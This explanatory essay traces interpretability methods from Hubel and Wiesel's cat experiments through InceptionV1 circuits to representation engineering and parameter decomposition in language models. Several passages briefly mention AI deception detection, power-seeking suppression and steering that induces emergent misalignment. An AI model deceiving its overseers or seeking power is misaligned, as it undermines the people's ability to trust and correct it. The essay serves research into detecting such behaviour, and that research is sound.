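# Did interpretability's start in vision shape methods that transfer poorly to language models and agents?

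## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal activity and its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Researchers developed many of its methods on networks that classify images, and several of those methods closely resemble ones that neuroscientists had used since the late 1950s to study the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes signals from the eyes. Researchers now apply these methods to language models and have begun to apply them to agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. Researchers disagree about whether the methods suit these systems, and much of the disagreement concerns assumptions that go back to a series of experiments on cats.

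### Cells that respond to lines

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began to record from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Stephen Kuffler, whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins they had joined, had mapped cells in the retina with small spots of light. He found that light on a small central region and light on the surrounding ring had opposite effects on a cell's firing. Hubel and Wiesel tested cortical cells with the same spots and made almost no progress for about a month. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalled working on one cell for three or four hours without result, until it fired rapidly as they pushed a glass slide with a black dot on it into their projecting instrument. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when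 the line fell within a narrow range of orientations.

After this the search became more orderly. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, described 45 cells, each observed for two to nine hours. They shone a small spot of light at one place after another to map where it raised or lowered a cell's firing, then tried slits of light. One cell responded weakly to a round spot, strongly to a vertical slit one degree wide and eight degrees long, and not at all to a horizontal slit. Its map showed a vertical strip where light excited the cell, with a region on each side where light inhibited it. The cell responded differently to the two slits because the vertical one covered only the strip, while the horizontal one covered a little of the strip and more of the regions beside it.

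Three years later, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) divided a larger sample of 303 cells into 233 "simple" and 70 "complex" ones. A map made with spots predicts how a simple cell responds to other shapes, but not how a complex cell does. Often a complex cell could not be mapped this way at all, because small spots had little effect or gave mixed responses everywhere. It still required a line or edge at the right orientation, but the line could fall anywhere within a fairly large region.

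Hubel and Wiesel explained both types by pooling. They suggested that a simple cell receives signals from cells at the previous stage whose round central regions lie along a straight line. A complex cell receives signals from many simple cells that share one orientation and differ slightly in position, so a line of that orientation anywhere in the region excites at least one of them, which in turn excites the complex cell. They also wondered whether complex cells might send signals to higher-order cells that respond to a whole form wherever it appears.

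Hubel and Wiesel inferred this from the shapes of the maps. Nobody had traced the wiring, and they wrote that the ideal experiment, examining a cell's inputs one by one, was beyond the techniques of the day. They had some anatomical support, since cells with the same preferred orientation lie together in columns, where they could easily connect, but they still called their schemes "tentative". Nearly twenty years later, Hubel said that the exact connections behind orientation preference were still unknown. By then the next stage of their hierarchy had also needed revision, because some of the cells they had named "hypercomplex" for responding best to lines of limited length turned out to be simple cells in every other way.

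Two assumptions from this work spread well beyond it. One is that the brain contains localized detectors, single cells whose activity signals one describable thing, such as a vertical edge. The other is hierarchical composition, the building of complex detectors from simpler ones, stage by stage. The method also assumes that an experimenter can characterise a cell by the inputs that excite it. This third assumption is easier to overlook because it looks like mere procedure. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019), a history of the idea that one cell might stand for one's grandmother, identifies three similar assumptions in the neuroscience of the period: selective response, the clustering of specialised cells in particular brain regions, and the convergence of signals up a hierarchy.

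Hubel and Wiesel were more careful about the third assumption than many who came after them. They noted that once spot maps fail, the experimenter has to find a cell's best stimulus by trial and error, and may judge it to be more or less complicated than it is. They had also warned in 1959 that their electrodes might miss small cells, or cells that stay silent until something drives them.

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow turned this outlook into a general doctrine about single neurons. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* quotes his claim that perceptions arise from the activity of a rather small number of cells in a very large, mostly silent population. On his account, each active cell responds selectively to a key pattern, its "trigger feature", and keeps doing so when other conditions change.

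### Receptive fields and tuning curves

Hubel and Wiesel defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, from which light can influence its firing. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a review of methods common to neuroscience and machine learning, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2019) observe that researchers now often use the term to mean the "preferred stimulus", the input that produces the largest response. This report uses the term for both the part of the input that matters to a cell and the pattern in it that changes the response. The difference still matters because a map of the receptive field shows what lowers a cell's firing as well as what raises it, whereas a preferred stimulus shows only what raises it most.

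An example with invented numbers shows how the two ideas fit together. Suppose a cell's receptive field is a grid of three squares by three, and the cell fires 4 times a second in the dark. Each lit square in the middle column adds 12 spikes a second, and each lit square in the left or right column subtracts 6. A vertical bar of light on the middle column gives 4 + 36 = 40 spikes a second. A horizontal bar on any row lights one square in each column, which gives 4 − 6 + 12 − 6 = 4, the same as darkness. Light over the whole grid also gives 4. Actual simple cells behave much like this. Hubel remarked on how exactly excitation and inhibition cancelled, both for diffuse light and for lines at right angles to the preferred one.

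A tuning curve plots the response as one property of the input varies. Here the experimenter keeps the bar centred and tilts it:

| Tilt from vertical (degrees) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes per second (invented) | 40 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

*Sense and the Single Neuron* (Parker and Newsome, 1998) calls a cell "tuned" if its response is strongest at one value, or a narrow range of values, and declines steadily on either side. By that definition, this cell is tuned to vertical, and it would be natural to call it a vertical-line detector.

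But the label leaves something out. A rate of 16 could come from a bar tilted ten degrees to the left or right, or from a single spot in the middle square, since 4 + 12 = 16. Telling these three stimuli apart would require comparing this cell with others. The curve also covers only the property that the experimenter chose to vary. If nobody had lengthened the bar, the cells that stop responding to long lines would have seemed ordinary. And a tuning curve describes what drives a cell without establishing what the cell is for. Parker and Newsome hold that selectivity alone does not show that a cell has a specific role in perception. They ask for more evidence, including that interfering with the cells changes what the animal perceives.

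### From cells to units

An image classifier is a network that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a label, such as "dog". It is made of layers of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by its weights and adds up the results. In the most common design, it then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, which is close to the arithmetic of the invented cell above. AlexNet, the network that made the approach famous, has 8 layers and 60 million weights and other adjustable numbers, and later networks are often much larger. In a convolutional network, the usual type for images until recently, a unit in an early layer receives input from a small patch of the picture, and units in later layers combine those patches into larger ones. Barrett and colleagues point out that the visual system inspired this design. Receptive fields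 that grow from stage to stage are therefore partly built into such a network, so finding them there is weaker evidence for a general law than it may appear.

Most of today's language models use a different design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights for that token and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted average of what it reads from them to the token's residual stream. The MLP layer then processes each position separately, with units much like those of an image classifier. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute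 a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to make this next-token prediction more accurate. To write, the model chooses a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The older terms, such as "receptive field" and "tuning curve", do not fit a language model as neatly. Attention can reach back to any earlier token from the first layer on, so a unit's receptive field may be everything the model has read so far. There is also no obvious equivalent of tilting a bar, so someone who wants a tuning curve for a unit must first decide which property of a text to vary.

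Interpretability researchers have largely moved from studying units to studying features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents. Most researchers take it to be a direction in the network's activity space, which has one axis for each unit in a layer. The layer's activity at any moment is a point in this space, and a direction is a particular mixture of units. A single unit is the special case in which the mixture contains only that unit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, proposed that features in this sense are the fundamental elements of neural networks, with curve detectors as its leading example. The paper's wording was deliberately speculative, and the definition of a feature is still loose. The essay *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* lists the lack of a satisfactory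 account of what features are among the field's unsolved problems. Weights join features into circuits, which are sets of features or units whose connections together carry out an identifiable computation.

One reason for the move was that many units resist a label. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, and InceptionV1 has one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked that these have no subtle common element: the unit responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny bonnets. Such units make circuits hard to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and the researcher cannot consider them one at a time. (Neuroscientists have a related term, mixed selectivity, for brain cells that respond to combinations of task variables.)

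The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Two units can illustrate this if their activity can be negative as well as positive. Their possible activities form a flat plane, in which three features can be drawn as arrows of length 1, with 120 degrees between each pair. A feature's reading is how far the current activity extends along its arrow. When only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −½, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −½. A later unit that treats negative values as zero then recovers the right answer. When two features are present at once, each reads only ½, so the scheme works well only if features seldom occur together. It also makes units polysemantic, because three features have to share two units.

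If superposition is common, the idea of a localized detector still applies in an altered form, because a single direction may signal one describable thing even where no single unit does.

### Two claims and three views

The title question contains a historical claim, that work on vision shaped interpretability's methods, and an empirical one, that those methods transfer poorly to language models and agents. Either can be true without the other. A method may come from the study of visual cortex and still work well on text, and methods might fail on language models for reasons unrelated to vision, such as the number of units and features to inspect. The methods may also have origins outside vision. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* traces nearly all of the field's concepts to computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of cognition through networks of simple units. Those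 traditions also supplied the idea that a representation can be spread over many units.

Even if both claims are true, a full "yes" requires that the part of a method that fails came from vision. "Poorly" also implies a comparison, so a method that explains little about a language model has transferred poorly only if it explained more about an image classifier.

Researchers hold three views on these points. Some think the assumptions from vision are misleading because language models and agents represent abstract content in the joint activity of many units and in processes that unfold over time. They argue that searching for detectors and the inputs that activate them most will miss or misdescribe this content. Defenders of the methods reply that features and circuits carry over if researchers look for directions rather than single units. Others think the methods were already weak in vision,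 so the move to language models did not cause their problems.

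## The case that assumptions from vision mislead

People who think interpretability adopted the wrong assumptions often begin with an argument about which facts about the brain should count as an explanation of thought. David Barack of the University of Pennsylvania and John Krakauer of Johns Hopkins University made this argument in 2021, and within three years AI researchers had turned it into a programme for studying language models.

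### Circuits or spaces

Barack and Krakauer distinguish two ways of explaining cognition. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by working out which cells excite or inhibit which others. Its proponents expect to explain planning, memory and decisions the same way, by finding the cells and their connections and then establishing what each cell does to the signals it receives. The Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield, explains cognition in terms of a representational space. Each point in this space is a possible pattern of activity across a population of cells, and thinking is movement through the space or the transformation of one space into another.

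The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views differ on how to explain a much-studied task in which a monkey watches a field of dots, some drifting together and the rest moving at random, and reports the direction of the drift with an eye movement. In the Sherringtonian account, cells in one visual area signal motion, cells in a later area add up those signals, and the eyes move once the total reaches a threshold. But many cells in the later area don't individually show this adding up, which appears when researchers combine the cells' activity. A Hopfieldian treats the path of this combined activity as the explanation and the single cells as a detail of how the brain produces it.

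The dispute is therefore about which description provides the explanation, not simply about single cells versus populations. A Sherringtonian can accept a population code, which is information carried by the joint activity of many cells, as long as the connections among the cells account for it, and a Hopfieldian can accept that some cells respond selectively.

Barack and Krakauer argue that circuits explain reflexes but not thought, because a thought is about something and can be about it even when the thing is absent. Someone planning a flight, for example, can think of an aeroplane that is nowhere in view. A cell that fires at pictures of aeroplanes passes only the easier test of responding to what is shown, which is the test researchers learned to apply from studying visual cortex.

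They also argue from the number of paths the brain would need. If only single cells carry meaning, each meaning needs its own path from cell to muscle, even when two meanings, such as hello and help, use the same wave of the hand. The number of paths would then become very large. One cell could carry several meanings, perhaps at different firing rates, but the brain might be unable to use such a complicated code. A thought such as "snow is white" would need either its own cell or separate cells for its parts, and with separate cells nothing would represent the whole thought.

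This is strong evidence against the idea that each cell has its own meaning. It is weaker evidence against circuits in general, because a circuit can also connect populations or features. Barack and Krakauer reply that their preferred description covers more systems, since the activity of any circuit also traces a path through some space. But a description that fits every system does not explain any one of them just by fitting it, and they grant that there is still no theory of what movements along these paths compute. Their main target is Sherrington's account of reflexes. Hubel and Wiesel's pooling scheme follows the same pattern, but if Barack and Krakauer are right, vision is one field where a misleading style of explanation succeeded, and not necessarily the field where it began.

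### Representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to AI. They classed mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network from its units and circuits, as Sherringtonian, and thought it unlikely that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle. Part of their evidence was that a common type of image classifier keeps working after researchers remove entire layers, and that language models show similar resilience. But a circuit with redundant parts would also survive such damage, and evidence from image classifiers cannot show that circuit explanations fail because of something specific to language.

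Their alternative is to study patterns of activity across a whole layer. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides this work into reading such patterns and using them to control the model. To find a pattern for honesty, Zou and colleagues run each statement in a set through the model twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They record a layer's activity at each token of the response, which has the same words in both runs, and subtract one record from the other. This cancels much of what the runs share, such as the topic, and leaves what the instruction changed.

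An invented layer of two units shows what the subtraction can find. For one statement, the layer's activity is (4, 1) under the honest instruction and (3, 0) under the dishonest one. For another, it is (1, 4) and (0, 3). Neither unit alone separates the two conditions, because each unit's activity is 1 or 4 in the honest runs and 0 or 3 in the dishonest ones, and these ranges overlap. But subtracting the dishonest activity from the honest activity gives (1, 1) for both statements. Reading along that direction means adding the two units' activities, which gives 5 in both honest runs and 3 in both dishonest ones. To steer the model, a researcher adds (1, 1) to the layer's activity while the model runs, which changes (3, 0) to (4, 1).

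In a real model the differences never agree exactly, so Zou and colleagues usually compute the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. They first reverse the sign of every second difference, because differences that all pointed the same way would hardly vary. This gives an axis but doesn't show which end means "honest", so they use a few labelled examples to determine that and to choose the layer that gives the best reading. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

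Zou and colleagues tested the method on now-obsolete models using TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest Llama 2 chat model got 29.9% right under standard scoring, and 69.8% when the researchers instead chose the answer with the highest reading along a truthfulness direction. Steering with a difference computed anew for each question raised the 13-billion-parameter model from 35.9% to 54.0%, close to the score of the far larger GPT-4, but took more than three times the usual computation. Steering with a single fixed direction reached only 42.4%, and it added about three points to the 7-billion-parameter model's score of 31.0%. Most of the gain from steering thus depended on a new comparison for each question, which fits poorly with the idea that one honesty direction works everywhere.

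*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes early optimism about steering that faded as researchers learned that it does not work uniformly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of the variation to the activity used to compute the direction. Steering works better when the individual differences point the same way as their average, and when the two conditions form well-separated clusters. In the invented layer, both differences were (1, 1). If the second had been (1, −1), the average would have been (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from each and suits neither statement. When differences scatter like this, the layer may have no single direction for the concept. Adding a direction can also affect behaviour that its label does not cover. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) took directions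 from models fine-tuned on a narrow task and reports that adding them can induce misbehaviour in other domains.

A direction that accurately detects a concept may not be one that the model uses. Zou and colleagues found this when they compared ways of extracting a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, produced the direction that detected utility most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing that direction had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. Other directions detected utility accurately and also changed behaviour when manipulated, but even these don't show how the model computes desirability or what later layers do with the result.

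Representation engineering also keeps more of the older outlook than its founding argument implies. Like most searches for features, it assumes that a concept is a direction in activity space, so both would fail on a concept with a curved or scattered representation. It gave up the localized detector, but the researcher still picks a property, writes inputs that vary it and records what changes, much as Hubel and Wiesel did with the angle of a line. Zou and colleagues liken their procedure to brain imaging.

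Their evidence on agents is thin. They trained small add-on matrices to suppress power-seeking and immoral tendencies, then had the altered models play 30 text-based games. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5, while the game reward barely changed, from 19.5 to 19.4. These scores are averages over whole games, so they show that the behaviour shifted but not how the model pursued its goals from step to step.

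### Can an explanation be both short and detailed?

Dan Hendrycks, who worked on *Representation Engineering*, later gave a more general reason to give up on circuits. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers want an account of a huge model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and that these aims are incompatible. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they reason, a far smaller model could probably do the same work. A short explanation must therefore omit the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the dangerous ones. They want interpretability to begin with large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they study weather without following every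 molecule of air.

A terabyte is about a billion times as large as a kilobyte, so the argument is convincing against any attempt to explain a whole model in one paragraph. Most circuit studies, however, try to explain only one behaviour on a limited range of inputs. A long explanation can also be useful if people or other programs can look up the part they need.

The argument also applies to the remedy. A steering direction is a single list of a few thousand numbers and leaves out far more than a circuit does. Zou and colleagues reported a failure of the kind that worries Hendrycks and Hiscott: their immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. The objection also doesn't depend on a move from images to language. If size and complexity are the obstacle, they were already an obstacle in vision, and Hendrycks and Hiscott illustrate the objection by quoting Geoffrey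 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on a system that recognises pedestrians.

### Mechanisms in place of features

Lee Sharkey also thinks the field inherited misleading assumptions, but draws almost the opposite lesson. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey observes that neuroscientists mostly study activity and seldom study the strengths of connections, perhaps because connections in living tissue are hard to measure. In an artificial network, every weight is available. Goodfire, where Sharkey works, describes what current methods reveal as "the shadows that computations cast on activations". Sharkey proposes treating mechanisms in the weights as the basic parts of a network, and defining a feature as whatever property of the input triggers a mechanism.

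Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that should be faithful, minimal and simple. They are faithful if they add up to the original weights, minimal if as few as possible are needed to reproduce the network's behaviour, and simple if each has as little computational machinery as possible.

A layer with inputs *a* and *b* and outputs 3*a* + *b* and *a* + 3*b* can be split into components in more than one way. One split has a component for each output, so the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both need both components. In another split, one component computes *a* + *b* and adds twice the result to each output, while the other computes *a* − *b*, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second. The input (1, 1) then needs only the first component, because *a* − *b* is zero, and (1, −1) needs only the second, because *a* + *b* is zero. Both splits are faithful,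 since their components add up to the layer's outputs, and in both each component reads one direction and writes one direction, but minimality favours the second split.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Sharkey and others, 2025) introduced the approach, and early successes came from toy networks. Christensen and Smith (2025) extended a later version to GPT-2 small, an early language model, and located components for concepts such as golf and basketball. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has taken the approach furthest on a complete language model. It tightened a fourth requirement that the version Christensen and Smith used already had. The requirement is that removing the components an input does not need, in any combination, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Without it, one could make up a separate component for every training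 text, each giving the right output for its own text, and then add one more component to make the sum come out right. The result would be a lookup table that revealed nothing about the network. The earlier version checked random combinations during training, and Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the combinations that change the output most.

They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the table that converts tokens to vectors. They split the remaining 28 million parameters into 9,972 active components. The model uses an average of 205 of these at each token. Many respond to recognisable things, such as the word "it" or an opening bracket. When the researchers allowed up to four times as many components, the number in use hardly changed, whereas methods that decompose activity kept breaking broad features into narrower ones. The components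 also span attention heads. One pair directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, a job researchers usually attribute to a single head.

A test on brackets shows why the fourth requirement matters. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 components that predict the bracket correctly when all the others are off. An ordinary ablation study, which removes parts of a network to see what changes, might have ended with that result. But the prediction failed completely once the search procedure could turn some of the other components partly back on. The 14 components therefore trace some core pathways but omit much of the computation.

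The full decomposition has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's output probabilities moved when the search procedure attacked supposedly irrelevant components, where zero means no change. The result was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They also edited one component by hand so that the model would complete any emoticon with a surprised face. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects, even though they had picked the task because it suited their method.

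The component counts also bear on the argument about length, because the full set of components is roughly as large as the weights it explains. Each component consists of a direction to read and a direction to write, which together take 1,536 or 3,840 numbers depending on the matrix, so all 9,972 components contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. The account is short only for a given token, where 205 components contain fewer than a million. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly reply that nobody has yet compressed the model as a whole.

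One objection to the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* matters especially for agents. A reader of the post announcing the paper pointed out that the method looks for components that act on only a few tokens, while the mechanisms most worth finding, such as those behind sustained deception, might act on many. Someone who replied conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if all were active on every token, but expected the problem to ease as soon as their use varied.

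### Whether the two descriptions exclude each other

Zou and colleagues study activity and set connections aside, while Sharkey studies the connection weights because activity shows only the results of a computation. Both reject something that interpretability took from neuroscience, but each treats as secondary what the other studies, and they cannot both be right about that.

Some neuroscientists doubt that anyone has to choose between circuits and representational spaces. Barack and Krakauer themselves consider using circuits to explain older, more specialised structures, such as the spinal cord, and spaces to explain flexible ones. Both spoke at *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, a workshop at the 2023 Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN) conference. Its organisers listed what the Hopfieldian view had yet to incorporate,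 including the varied functions of different cell types, the usefulness of tuning curves and the circuits that give rise to representational spaces. Finding a steering direction in a language model likewise doesn't explain which circuits produce the space it lies in.

Describing a model only by its circuits or only by its population activity is risky. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, reports that fully explaining a circuit can require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. It also reports that a low-dimensional summary of a population's activity can describe a model well on familiar data but fail on new data.

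The first comparison on larger language models favours using both weights and activity. Bushnaq and colleagues had called their weight-based approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on single weight matrices from three models. They gave a language model four texts that activate a component and one that does not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With the components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the success rate was 37% on GPT-2 small, 20% on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 22% on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. When Cao and colleagues tied each weight component to a feature in the model's activity, the rates were 68%, 62% and 57%. They also dropped the training objective that makes components removable in any combination, because it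 had mixed or negative effects. Their components are easier to label, but they lack the safeguard that showed the 14-component account of the bracket was incomplete.

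## The case that features and circuits carry over

Most of these criticisms apply to a research programme that Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, and several colleagues set out in 2020. Its supporters expect it to work on language models because it relies on reading a network's weights, which language models have just as image models do. But the initial evidence came almost entirely from one image classifier, InceptionV1.

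### Three claims and a test case

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the fundamental elements of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models with different tasks. They called the third claim universality. They compared their claims to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also turn out to be wrong.

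Many researchers at the time doubted that units meant anything in particular. Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes a unit that seems to detect dog heads but might respond only to snouts, or to a kind of fur that occurs only on heads. Olah and colleagues therefore chose a test case less disputed than head detectors but less widely accepted than edge detectors. It was a group of ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines and edges, each at a different orientation. They offered seven arguments that these units really detect curves.

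Four of the arguments concern the inputs that activate the units. In feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase one unit's activity. For these units, the result is reliably a curve. This helps to show that curves cause the activity, since everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the unit's activity, whereas a photograph contains much that makes no difference. The team also looked through ImageNet, the photographs InceptionV1 was trained on. Curves at the expected orientation produced the strongest responses, and flatter or tilted curves produced moderate ones. The team then drew artificial curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The units responded only near the expected orientation, and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. Finally, the team rotated photographs that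 activated one unit, and as its response faded, the response of the unit with the next orientation grew.

The other three arguments concern the connections between units. The weights leading into the units implement a recognisable method for detecting curves. The units' output goes to other units that respond to things involving curves, such as circles, spirals and rounded surfaces. When the team set weights by hand, following their own account of the method, the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

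Olah and colleagues describe using photographs, artificial stimuli and tuning curves as classic methods of visual neuroscience, and they thank Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves. Feature visualisation and the arguments about connections need more access than Hubel and Wiesel had. The first requires knowing how each pixel affects a unit, and the second requires knowing each weight.

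To estimate how much of one unit's activity curves account for, Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the unit had responded to them. The unit was active in 11% of cases, usually weakly. When strong responses counted for more than weak ones, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its activity. The true share is probably higher, because many of the other images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Still, the evidence for the label "curve detector" comes mainly from strong responses, which are rare.

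### How the weights build a curve detector

The curve detectors receive most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights from one earlier unit to one curve detector form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each position in a patch of the picture. If the two units prefer the same orientation, the positive weights trace a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. The later unit therefore becomes more active when the earlier one responds at points all along an arc. If the earlier unit prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

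An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose the arc crosses five squares. In each square, a matching early detector adds 2 to the later unit's total and an opposing one subtracts 2. The unit then subtracts a constant 4 and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative.

| Line shown | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Complete arc | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 |
| Arc that stops after two squares | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
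| S-shaped line, three squares matching and two opposing | 6 − 4 − 4 = −2 | 0 |
| Arc bent the opposite way | −10 − 4 = −14 | 0 |

An account like this also predicts what an edit will do. If a researcher deletes the negative weights, the S-shaped line gives 6 − 4 = 2, and the unit begins to respond to it. Olah and colleagues argue that such predictions make claims about circuits falsifiable in a way that claims about a whole network seldom are.

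The scheme closely resembles Hubel and Wiesel's explanation of simple cells, except that its inputs are arranged along an arc instead of a straight line. Hubel and Wiesel could not examine a cell's inputs one by one, but in InceptionV1 researchers can do this by reading a table of weights.

The table also contains many small weights whose role the team did not understand. To test whether the part they understood was enough, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built a replacement from scratch, using a short program to fill in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, starting from the pixels. Olah said the circuit had about 50,000 weights in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. The artificial and original units responded similarly to the same drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations,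 but the artificial units were less robust to colour and texture.

This is a demanding test, since a mistaken account would probably have produced units that respond to something else. It shows that the method the team described is enough to detect drawn curves. The trained network may also do more, and the weaker performance on colour and texture suggests that some of the small weights matter.

### Dog heads, cars and the rest of the network

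Olah and colleagues also studied features more complex than curves. They traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers, with one pathway for heads that face left and a mirror-image pathway for heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and the two then converge on units that respond to a head facing either way, much as Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells pool the signals of simple cells. Units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side, though the team had half expected to find units that respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah reported that when the team removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

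They also found a unit that detects cars from their parts. Its weights are positive for windows in the upper part of its receptive field and for wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no comparable car detector and spreads the car signal over several units that respond mainly to dogs, which led the team to propose superposition.

Researchers found some features nobody had been looking for, so the method did more than confirm what they expected. One family of units responds to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and smooth texture on the other. These units puzzled the team until they realised that this pattern often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

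In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision, the first few layers. Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) puts the number of units in early vision, broadly defined, at about 1,000. If both figures refer to the same layers, the team understood around 800 early units and about 2,200 (roughly a quarter) of the other 9,000. The difference is partly due to the team's concentration on the early layers, but it still means that the best evidence for the programme concerns the simplest features.

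*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a later study of another image classifier, AlexNet, supports but also complicates the idea that small circuits account for much of a network's performance. The researchers removed connections and measured how well the remaining circuit could replace a category's output unit. The median circuit needed only 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the original score. With about 13%, it typically did better than the full network. The researchers suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between pathways. If so, a circuit studied alone can perform its task well without showing how it interacts with the rest of the network.

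### Directions from the start

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues already defined features as directions, though most of the programme's early examples were single units and critics sometimes describe it as a search for single units with clear meanings. The paper also presented a unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts as a major challenge. Olah also asked whether networks contain features that researchers never notice because each is a small part of many units.

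There is now evidence that InceptionV1 does. The ten curve detectors leave gaps at some orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find directions that fill several of these gaps. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

So a concept without a unit of its own is not evidence against the programme. This makes the programme more plausible but also harder to refute, because a layer has far more directions than units, and a researcher who fails with one direction can always try another. The arguments about connections partly address this problem by giving researchers ways to test a proposed direction. It should receive inputs that make sense, send its output to features that can use it, and change the network's behaviour in predictable ways when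 someone edits it.

### Why supporters expect the methods to transfer

The general argument for transfer compares a network to software, and the comparison doesn't depend on the network processing images. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah likens a network's weights to a compiled program that people can reverse engineer to learn how it works. In this comparison, features are the variables and weights are the instructions.

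*Zoom In* strengthens this argument. Olah and colleagues found that some of their methods became laborious as features grew more abstract, while arguments about connections remained easy to apply. For example, drawing a curve at a chosen angle is easy, but doing the same for a dog's head requires a three-dimensional model of a dog. The methods that become hardest to use as features grow abstract include those borrowed most directly from visual neuroscience, and the programme could lose some of them and keep its core. However, as Olah put it, researchers can understand the weights only if they understand the units that the weights connect. A language model's weights therefore can't be explained if nobody can label its features.

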